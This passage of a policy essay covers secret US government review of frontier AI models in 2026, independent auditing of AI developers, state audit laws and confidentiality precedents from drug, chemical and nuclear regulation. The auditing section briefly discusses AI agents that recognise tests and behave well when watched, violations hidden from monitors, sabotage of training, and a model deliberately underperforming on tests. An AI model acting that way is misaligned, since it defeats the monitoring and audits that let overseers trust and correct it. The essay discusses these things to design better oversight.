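Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* a few weeks after the order. He has a tie to OpenAI, whose newest model the government was then restricting, but he says the essay doesn't represent the company's views, officially or unofficially. Ball thinks the security concerns are legitimate. He objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to satisfy the government, so officials will refuse every broad release until some standard exists. He argues that delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. He also doubts that companies can work out good safeguards without watching large numbers of people use their models.

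Smaller companies may never have heard the rules. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that those without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Nolan reports that firms working with open weights don't know whether they can submit a model, and that some fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026, *The Next Web*) reported that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published. Supporters of the secret review can reply that it is voluntary and that the companies most likely to need the rules have seen them. That is a fair answer for OpenAI, but not for a company that might build a covered model next year.

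The public can't tell whether a model passed review quickly because it was safe or because officials liked the company. The choice of trusted partners raises the same suspicion. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria for eligibility, and she calls this industrial policy without accountability. Before the order, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* to letting companies help design the review of their own products. Members of Congress can sometimes examine secret programmes on the public's behalf, which would help, but the order doesn't require anyone to report to them on the reviews.

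Ball also argues that the order in effect created an involuntary licensing regime. De Mooy argues more cautiously that a process run at the White House's discretion could become permanent without anyone outside having had a say. The order's text counts against both arguments, and De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create new mandatory rules or licences unless a law already grants the power. But the government has other powers, including export controls, and a company that expects officials to use them if it refuses a review isn't choosing freely.

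### What export controls publish and what they classify

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, as they have long done with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. She proposes dividing the information as export controls do. For decades, the American government has published the thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption or performance figures for computer chips, so that companies could check whether the rules applied to their products, but it has kept its assessment methods classified.

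Officials could publish which AI cyber capabilities trigger a review and keep the tests secret. A public rule might, for example, cover any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Developers would know what the government was looking for, but not which networks or flaws the test would use, so it would be hard to train a model specifically for the test.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read an encryption key's length off the design, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. The nearest equivalent is the computing power used for training, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy points out that developers can stay just below a computing threshold, or add dangerous skills after training with little extra computing. She would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

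She also sets five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

| Question | Under the order and the reported framework | What De Mooy asks for |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests | Unclassified categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the decision process |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days; no public rule on extensions | A maximum period, then release by default unless officials invoke a defined legal power |
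| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and officials choose together | Published eligibility criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No appeal procedure in the order, which creates no enforceable rights | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing that the order guarantees | Yearly statistics, summaries to Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction with its basis |

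De Mooy would keep specific technical findings confidential, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Almost nothing in the case for secrecy conflicts with this position.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government held back models from two companies in the summer of 2026. It had not yet finished the framework, so these cases show how it used its discretion but don't test the framework.

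The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing. Forlini reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also came under export controls that month. Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days, which would fit if both dates are counted or if users regained access on 1 July.

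Secrecy was partly justified until Anthropic had a fix for the technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and officials and the company settled the matter within three weeks. But customers lost a product they depended on, and there were no public criteria for suspending or restoring it. Anthropic said even the letter it received lacked specifics. The government had used export controls without the published threshold that usually comes with them. The public later learned about the cause and the repair largely from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the model was safe again.

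With GPT-5.6, officials seem to have got a similar result without a legal order. Ball wrote in June that OpenAI appeared to be limiting the model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. De Mooy says the restriction lasted two weeks, and OpenAI released the model fully on 9 July. She argues that the episode left basic questions open, including when the review period starts and what happens when it ends.

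The outcome counts against Ball's prediction that officials would refuse every broad release until they had a standard, because they accepted this one three weeks before the framework was due. But it supports his other complaint, since nobody outside could see what had changed between the limited release and the full one, so the next developer couldn't learn what to do from it.

### What the Great American AI Act would publish

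In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a competing plan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On 23 July they introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

Neither is law. Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass the wider package this year, with major pieces waiting for a House vote, according to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) in Townhall, a conservative outlet. But his partnership with Trahan looks shaky. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she is reworking the Frontier Act to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which probably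 favours her version, but Broadband Breakfast noted in late November that she had released only a summary of it.

Under the June draft, large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and give reasons for any major change. All frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deployed it, covering their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of third parties. They could redact much the same material as in California but would have to justify each redaction. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the quality of the reports and the justifications, which would address one of California's main weaknesses.

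Incident reports would go to CAISI in confidence, as would reports on the risk from internal use, though the draft sets no schedule for the latter. Large developers would also have to hire licensed auditors, who would send their findings to CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft. (The White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement, also involves outside auditors.)

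The draft would still allow secret review. CAISI would need a company's consent to publish information the company gave it for testing and standards work, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. The publication duties would apply to developers, so they would not require the White House to release its own framework.

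## The case for independent auditors who attest to confidential evidence

Investors rarely see a company's bank statements before they buy its shares. They rely on an auditor who has seen them and signed an opinion on the accounts. Supporters of auditing want the same for frontier AI. An auditor who works for neither the developer nor the government would read the logs, test results and internal memos that the developer can't publish, and then publish a conclusion anyone can use.

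An independent auditor could check whether a developer's filter is running, compare the public summary with the confidential filing behind it, and tell the public the result. None of the other arrangements does all of this. People who read a published safety argument can't inspect the filter, people who read a summary can't see the filing, and a secret government review gives the public nothing to read.

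*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, argues at length for independent auditors. It says transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Developers' checks of their own work aren't enough, since the staff doing them may be pressured to narrow a test or sign off before a launch. Governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the checking themselves.

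Part of the argument is commercial. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one that makes the same claims, and customers can't tell the two apart. A credible audit would let the careful developer prove its claims. Each hospital or agency that wants to use the model could then rely on one shared assessment instead of investigating alone, and insurers, some of which now exclude harm from AI altogether, would get evidence they could price. These benefits shrink if only some companies take part, because audits cost money and the companies that skip them save it. (Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or might want to, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.)

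The paper also points to problems that British and American government testers found before release. These findings support outside access in general more than they support attestation, because finding a problem for a developer to fix is different from signing a public opinion. Attestation should add precision, since the person who signs has to state what they examined, what standard they applied and how sure they are.

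### From claim to opinion

Accountants already give opinions on subjects other than accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions and computer security. The main international standard for this work is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. American accountants follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which work similarly.

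A developer might claim that its monitoring misses under 1% of serious rule violations by the AI agents it uses internally. An auditor couldn't sign that claim, because it doesn't specify which agents or what period it covers. An auditor could examine a more specific claim, such as that from 1 January to 31 March 2027, the monitors missed under 1% of serious violations by agents working on the company's research code. The developer makes this claim and remains responsible for it, while the auditor only gives an opinion on it.

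The auditor then needs criteria for judging the claim. Here they would define a serious violation (such as using a login that nobody gave the agent, but not saving a file in the wrong folder) and a miss (no alert within an hour). Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Neutrality matters here because a developer could define a serious violation as one that its monitors recognise, and its miss rate would then always be zero. The people who rely on the report must also have access to the criteria, so if the public is to use the conclusion, the developer must publish its definitions, though it can keep its evidence private.

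The auditor then decides what evidence to collect, and might read logs, run the monitors on old transcripts, interview engineers and watch staff respond to an alert. A dashboard that the company prepared for the visit is weaker evidence than logs that the auditor extracted without the company's help.

The auditor also has to decide which errors are material, meaning that they could change the decisions of people who rely on the report. If the company counted 2,140 violations and the auditor counted 2,138, the difference wouldn't affect those decisions. But many readers would care if the monitors were off for a week on the computers that train the next model, even if average downtime for the quarter stayed below 1%.

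The report ends with an opinion, which takes one of four forms.

| What the auditor finds | Opinion |
|---|---|
| The claim holds in all material respects | Unqualified, or "clean" |
| The claim holds, apart from a week when the monitors were off on one group of computers | Qualified: the claim is fair "except for" that week |
| The monitors missed 8% of violations, across most of the company's work | Adverse: the claim is materially wrong |
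| Most of the logs for the quarter no longer exist | Disclaimer: the auditor can't reach an opinion |

Auditors also offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to a low level, then state that, in their opinion, the claim is fairly stated. For limited assurance, they do much less, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, then state that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. (American accountants call the two kinds of work an examination and a review.) An auditor who had interviewed three engineers and checked a spreadsheet could honestly give the second conclusion. Because most readers would take either conclusion as a pass, a public attestation on AI needs to state its level of assurance prominently.

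### What 300 checks can show

Suppose the auditor of the monitoring claim draws 300 violations at random from a list of all the serious ones that the company knows about, and finds that the monitors caught every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in 300 draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor wants to know how high p could be before such a clean result becomes implausible, which by convention means less than 5% likely:

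(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can report with 95% confidence that the monitors missed no more than about 1% of the violations on the list.

The sample of 300 is barely large enough, since the minimum is 299. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the evidence would no longer support the claim. An auditor who wants to allow for one miss has to plan for 473 violations from the start. Even a developer whose monitors miss only 0.5% of violations, well within the claim, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 checks without a miss. A developer that wanted to claim a miss rate under 0.1% would need almost 3,000 checks.

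The bound applies to the list as a whole and can be much looser for any part of it. If a tenth of the violations came from agents that work on training the next model, about 30 of the 300 would come from those agents. Finding no misses among those 30 shows only that the miss rate for that work is probably below 10%. An auditor who thought sabotage of training was the main danger would have to draw a separate sample for it.

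A larger sample can't fix a bad list, however. If the company compiled the list from its monitors' alerts, the monitors caught everything on it, and the audit would find no misses however bad the monitors were. The list has to come from another source, such as violations that staff found by hand. Even then it leaves out violations that nobody knows of. If the monitors caught all 10,000 violations on the list but another 500 went unnoticed, the auditor would still find that they caught 300 out of 300, although the true miss rate is 500 in 10,500, or 4.8%.

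Instead of using the list, the auditor could read a random sample of everything the agents did. But if one task in 10,000 contains a serious violation, finding 300 such tasks would mean reading about three million. An AI model could do the reading, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when Anthropic searched its contractors' messages, but the auditor would then rely on another monitor that also misses some violations.

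Most auditors would probably plant violations instead, by giving an agent chances to break a rule and checking whether the monitors notice. This measures only how well the monitors catch violations that occur in tests. An agent that recognises the test may behave well, or may break the rule less carefully than it would elsewhere. The DeepSeek model that Fangcun AI examined often seemed to recognise when it was being tested. If violations in real work are better hidden than planted ones, the true miss rate is higher, and auditors can't tell from the 95% figure how much higher.

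The opinion also covers a period that has already ended. On 1 April, the developer could switch to a cheaper monitor, give its agents a new tool, or open a platform where the monitors don't run. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding list the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. The opinion on monitoring might hold only while the company uses the same monitor and gives its agents the same permissions. Auditors would periodically examine subjects that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or a serious incident, and run automated checks on settings that change daily. An automated check that classifiers were on might have caught the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within days, but only if the check had covered those platforms.

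### How much the auditor takes on trust

The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* rank audits by how much the auditor has to assume. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels and confirms more of it directly at the higher ones.

| Level | Access | Scope | What the audit can rule out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some nonpublic information, mostly as the company supplies it | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Errors visible in that material | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI in general |
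| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | More errors, including some that a test of one system would miss | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper, with fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Subtler errors, but not all significant deception | Not yet feasible |
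| AAL-4 | Deepest, with the fewest assumptions | The same full range | Materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the monitoring example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of violations and sample from it. At AAL-2, the auditor would also search the logs directly, interview the people who run the monitors, and ask whether any agents operate unmonitored. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had removed violations from the logs before the audit began.

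That last task shows why the higher levels aren't yet feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the records are complete, that the model under examination is the one in use, and that the company isn't running another model somewhere else. No established method can prove all this without giving the auditor access to almost everything, and anyone with that much access becomes a security risk. The paper suggests letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests having AI systems analyse data that the company can't share and pass on only the results, though somebody would then have to check those systems too.

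An audit of this kind also takes expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and few organisations have all of it. The paper proposes that auditors form consortia or use subcontractors, and that governments, philanthropists and the companies themselves pay for research and early trials at AAL-3. Even AAL-4, as the paper describes it, rules out only deception by the company, so a company could still report honestly on a model that had deliberately done badly on its tests.

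For now, any attestation relies partly on the developer's honesty. It can reassure people who think a developer is sincere but may have made mistakes. It is much less reassuring to people who think the developer might hide something, and they are presumably the ones who most want an audit.

### Two reports from one examination

Companies that store other companies' data already use a pair of documents much like the pair that supporters of AI auditing want. Both come from the AICPA's System and Organization Controls (SOC) programme. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant tests a company's controls against the AICPA's published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often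 six months or a year.

The SOC 2 report is a long document that describes the system and, in a Type 2 report, lists each control, how the auditor tested it and what went wrong. The AICPA restricts it to readers who know enough to interpret it, such as customers, business partners and regulators, and companies usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. The SOC 3 report is a short version that anyone may read. It contains the auditor's opinion, the company's own claim and an outline of the system, but not the tests or their results.

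The auditor uses the same criteria for SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports, and a company can get both from a single examination. If a control failure is serious enough for the auditor to qualify the SOC 2 opinion, the auditor can't give a clean SOC 3 opinion on the same system. This solves much of the problem of developers writing misleading summaries of their own regulatory filings, because the person who signs the public conclusion has read the confidential evidence and is answerable for both reports.

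A frontier developer could adopt the same pairing. The full report would contain the sampled violations, the weaknesses in the monitors and the logs. A public report of two or three pages would give the claim, the definitions, the period covered, the strength of assurance, the auditor's opinion and any qualification. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar arrangement, in which boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. But the paper would let either the auditor or the company publish the short version. Much of the advantage disappears if the company writes it and the auditor doesn't sign it.

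SOC reports also have weaknesses that an AI version would share. Publishing a SOC 3 report is voluntary, so a company that receives a qualified opinion can choose not to publish the report. The company also describes its own system and sets its boundary. An auditor could correctly give a clean opinion on filters for paying customers even if contractors used a platform outside that boundary. Accountants could issue comparable reports on data security only once they had agreed criteria, and nobody has yet settled on equivalent criteria for monitoring AI agents.

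### What a clean opinion would be about

A headline saying a developer "passed its safety audit" could mean that the company followed its framework, that the framework is adequate, or that the model is safe. An auditor can now attest to some of this, but not most of it.

Auditors are used to questions of fact, such as whether a company followed its framework. If the framework promises that filters will cover all customer traffic, or that a named officer will approve each release, an auditor can check the records. Vague promises, such as the common one that a company "may consider" pausing development, give the auditor nothing to check. Audits might push developers towards more precise wording, since a report full of untestable promises would look bad. But they might encourage vaguer wording if companies are fined for breaking precise promises.

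To attest that a framework is adequate, an auditor needs criteria for adequacy, preferably from someone other than the developer. An auditor could confirm that a framework addresses the ten subjects in SB 53, but there is no accepted measure of whether its danger thresholds are low enough, so that is a matter of judgment. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors compare companies with the best practice in the industry, but concedes that audits depend on having meaningful standards. Best practice may not be a high bar, since a company that matched it on every criterion would get only about half marks on the scale that Stelling and colleagues used to score safety frameworks. Experts can publish a reasoned view on whether a framework is good enough, but that would be a review like METR's, not an attestation.

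An auditor can attest to a narrow statement about a frontier model, for example that it scored below a given threshold on a given test with its filters off. No auditor can attest that the model is safe, because there is no agreed level of acceptable risk, tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability, and safety depends on what people and the model will do in the future.

These limits mean a developer with a bad framework could still get a clean opinion. If the framework allowed monitors to miss up to 20% of serious violations, and they missed 18%, the auditor would have to conclude that the company had complied with it.

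California's legislature made SB 813 less ambitious during drafting. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version, under which a new state commission would have written minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill once defined an audit as a check on whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, an audit covers only the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The narrower audit gives the public less useful information, but an auditor is much more likely to be able to obtain it.

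### Audit duties in Illinois, California and the White House Accord

Illinois has passed the first state law that requires frontier developers to hire auditors. California has passed two laws about auditors without requiring any developer to hire one, and six companies have promised the White House to bring in auditors.

| | What the auditor examines | Is an audit compulsory? | Start date | Who sees the result |
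|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer complied with its safety framework | Yes, every year, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2028 | The public, in summary and redacted form; the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| California SB 813 | Nothing directly; the state sets criteria for designating expert auditors | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state gets yearly reports about the auditors, not about developers |
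| California AB 1405 | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | No, but only registered auditors may do the work | 1 January 2029 | The developer |
| White House Accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | No; companies have committed to it voluntarily | Auditor to be in place by 31 December 2026 | An independent committee of the developer's board |

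#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls the act's yearly audit a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a move from self-reporting to verification. Most of the act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

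The act also has rules on the auditor's access, on keeping records and on publication, according to the legislative summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Carahsoft, a technology reseller, says in its guide to the law that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. It says the results also go to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, but doesn't make clear whether those officials get the unredacted report. If they don't, nobody outside the developer and the auditor could judge the redactions.

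Of the four arrangements, only this one publishes an auditor's findings about a named developer. It covers only whether the company followed its framework, which is the claim auditors are best able to check. So under the act, a developer with weak promises could presumably publish a good report every year.

#### California

California enacted its two laws on 9 September 2026. One, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations". These organisations will report every year on their methods, funding and governance. The act expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one.

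The legislation gives developers only a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Earlier drafts offered developers much more protection. At first, certification would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Dropping those provisions probably reduced demand for audits, but it also removed an obvious reason to look for a lenient auditor.

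From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or carrying out a covered audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor's report must give the scope of the audit, the results and the basis for them, and suitable remedies for each deficiency. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit extends to them, and list any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. That list would help readers most, because it would show them how much the auditor took on trust. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the act doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

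The auditor must also sign a statement confirming that the audit met the requirements of the act. A company that failed on every point would receive the same signed statement, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that the company had passed. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting requirements by following the AICPA's attestation standards, so California law now allows for claims, criteria and opinions of the kind described above.

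The definition of a covered audit is fairly broad. SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a nonprofit that examined a company's controls and reported whether they met the company's framework might well have to register, even if it considered its work research.

#### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promises to run internal controls and to have both an internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check that they work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes this wording. An independent committee of the board receives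 the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The clause mentions no other readers, so the public may learn only that an assessment took place.

Companies have a lot of freedom because they can choose either an "auditor" or an "evaluator". An evaluator could send the company a list of weaknesses in its monitors without ever signing a conclusion. That might be more useful for safety than a formal opinion, but it wouldn't be an attestation. The companies also don't have to use the same auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two clean reports could reflect very different amounts of work.

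Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they would need as criteria. The White House's phrase is also broader than the auditor's role under the Accord, which is to assess only whether controls work as intended, not whether the model is safe.

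Firms that sell assurance were quick to criticise the Accord. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose company Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, says the Accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules for the profession and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper rivals who skip the work. Both have an obvious interest in formal audit rules, but the worry about cheap audits is reasonable. Under the Accord, an auditor that offered limited assurance after a few interviews could compete for the same contract as one that planned to check 300 violations.

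## Whether confidentiality protects safety or hides weakness

AI developers give three reasons for withholding material: it contains trade secrets, its details could be dangerous, or disclosing it would discourage candour. Drug companies, chemical plants, nuclear operators and airlines have given the same reasons for decades. Regulators have written detailed rules in response, and in medicine, researchers have discovered what some companies withheld.

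### Trade secrets and the missing drug trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the failures. For a long time, it could largely choose which results to publish in medical journals, so officials saw a fairly complete record while doctors saw only a selection. If frontier AI developers give a regulator their full safety information and the public a summary, they will create much the same split.

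In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues compared the two records for 12 antidepressants. The FDA's reviews of these drugs covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The team searched for a journal article on each trial, contacted the companies, and compared the FDA's verdict with the impression the article gave. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the FDA's files are a good standard for comparison because companies have to register the trials they will use as evidence, so the agency knows about unpublished trials, and its review leaves less room for manipulating the analysis.

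The counts, which *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises, were as follows.

| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%). In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials appeared positive (94%). The published results also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The usual measure, effect size, is the difference in average improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% higher.

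The inflation varied considerably by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the effect size is 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% smaller for nefazodone. A doctor who discounted every drug's published effect by a quarter would therefore have misjudged both.

The 11 trials that became positive when published are the closest match for AI model reports, because nobody hid them. Each article presented a favourable result as the trial's main outcome, although the outcome the company had specified in advance showed no significant benefit. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes similar practices elsewhere. Published analyses often left out patients who had dropped out, some because the drug wasn't working, and companies recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide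 attempts under labels such as "emotional lability". A rule about marking redactions wouldn't have caught any of this, because none of it required a redaction.

The pattern extended beyond antidepressants. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, made the same kind of comparison for all the new drugs the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. Companies had published 128 of the 164 trials. The published papers left out 20 of the 43 main outcomes that didn't favour the drug.

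These studies don't prove that companies suppressed trials on purpose. Turner and his colleagues couldn't tell how often a company never wrote a trial up and how often a journal rejected it. Companies could also leave a failed trial unpublished without calling it a trade secret. All 12 drugs beat a placebo in the FDA's data, so the missing trials changed how effective the drugs looked but didn't overturn the decision to approve them.

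Still, the results count heavily against one assumption behind confidential filing, that the public is safe from a misleading account as long as a regulator holds an accurate one. The FDA had the failed trials on file all along, yet doctors kept reading the inflated version for years. Outsiders could correct it because the agency releases its reviews of approved drugs, but even those have gaps. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, Irving Kirsch and colleagues asked the FDA for its files on six antidepressants. The files lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the data for four of the nine on a manufacturer's website.

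Reporting has since improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others, compared with roughly one in ten of the unfavourable trials in the older group. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap of 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. Between the two groups of drugs, leading journals had begun to refuse trials not registered in advance, and Congress had required companies to post results in a public database. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from either change, and it covers only four newer drugs.

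### Who decides what is commercially confidential

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, went further and decided to publish the trial reports themselves under its Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015. Once the decision on a drug is final, the agency publishes the clinical reports that the company submitted when it applied for approval, but not data on individual patients.

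The company proposes redactions by sending the agency a copy with the passages marked and a table that justifies each one. The agency accepts or rejects each proposal, discusses the disputed ones with the company, and then makes the final decision. A company that still objects has to ask a court to stop publication.

The policy starts from the position that clinical data in general are not commercially confidential. It defines commercially confidential information as information that isn't already public and whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. A company might protect its manufacturing process or the details of a laboratory method it invented, but not normally the finding that its drug did no better than a placebo. It also has to explain how publishing the particular passage would do harm, and a general remark about competitors isn't enough. The EU's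 highest court ruled similarly in 2020, in a dispute over separate rules on public requests for documents, when it refused to let two drug companies presume that whole reports were confidential.

In its report on the first year of publication, the agency said it had accepted only about a quarter of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. Some of the companies were presumably testing the limits of a new policy. But the figure suggests that companies left to themselves would have withheld much more than they could justify. (Somebody also has to read all those pages. The agency suspended most publication in December 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and didn't restart until September 2023.)

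A similar rule for AI would let a developer protect its training methods, its data sources and the size of its computing clusters, but would require it to publish how often a model helped testers with a dangerous task and how often its filters failed. Under SB 53, the developer decides what counts as a trade secret, and no state official checks that decision.

AI companies have a stronger case for keeping their methods secret than drug companies do. A drug maker has patents, and usually several years in which rivals can't rely on its trial data, so it loses relatively little when others read its reports. A developer that reveals a better way to train a model may have no legal protection. This is a good argument for redacting the training method, but not the test results.

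### Dangerous detail at chemical and nuclear plants

An estimate of how far chlorine gas would spread from a burst tank is useful to people who live nearby, but it would also be useful to someone planning to attack the tank. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced this problem in the late 1990s, when its Risk Management Program began to require plans from facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Each plan includes a worst-case analysis. The company assumes that a single vessel or pipe fails and releases as much as it can in unfavourable weather, then estimates how far the cloud, fire or blast would reach and how many people live within that distance.

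The agency had planned to put the analyses online. The FBI and others objected that terrorists could search a national database for the deadliest targets. In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which kept the analyses off the internet while the government weighed the risk of terrorism against the benefits of disclosure. A rule issued in 2000 under the act set up at least 50 federal reading rooms. Anyone who shows identification can read the analyses for up to ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, as well as those for their own area. They can take notes but can't make copies. The act also required most facilities to explain their plans at a public meeting, including a summary of the worst case. It provided for fuller access for researchers who agreed not to pass the data on.

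The public can still learn any of these facts, but only slowly. A resident can find out whether a cloud from the local plant would reach the school. But because a person can look up only ten facilities a month, ranking all of the roughly 12,000 in the country would take about a century. The same limit would apply to a journalist who wanted to compare companies, which is a real drawback. It is hard to know whether the arrangement has prevented any attacks, because there would be no record of an attack that didn't happen.

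A reading room, where people can read documents but not copy them, works when the danger comes from having the whole collection, as it does with some AI safety evidence. It would meet much of Anthropic's concern about the monitoring weaknesses it left out of its public August report. But it would not work for a technique that gets past a model's filters, because a single visitor could write it down and leave with it. A developer has to withhold such a technique altogether until it has a fix.

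The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of the documents it receives unless the sender gives a good reason not to. Under a rule known as 10 CFR 2.390, a company that wants to withhold commercial information must submit an affidavit from a senior manager authorized to speak for it. The affidavit must identify each passage, give the basis for withholding it, and state the specific harm that publication would cause.

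The commission then considers whether the company has kept the information secret, whether companies customarily do, whether anyone could find it in public sources, and how badly publication would damage the company's competitive position. Even if the claim meets these tests, the commission must still decide whether the public's right to know the basis for its action outweighs the company's interest. If it refuses the company's request, it must give reasons.

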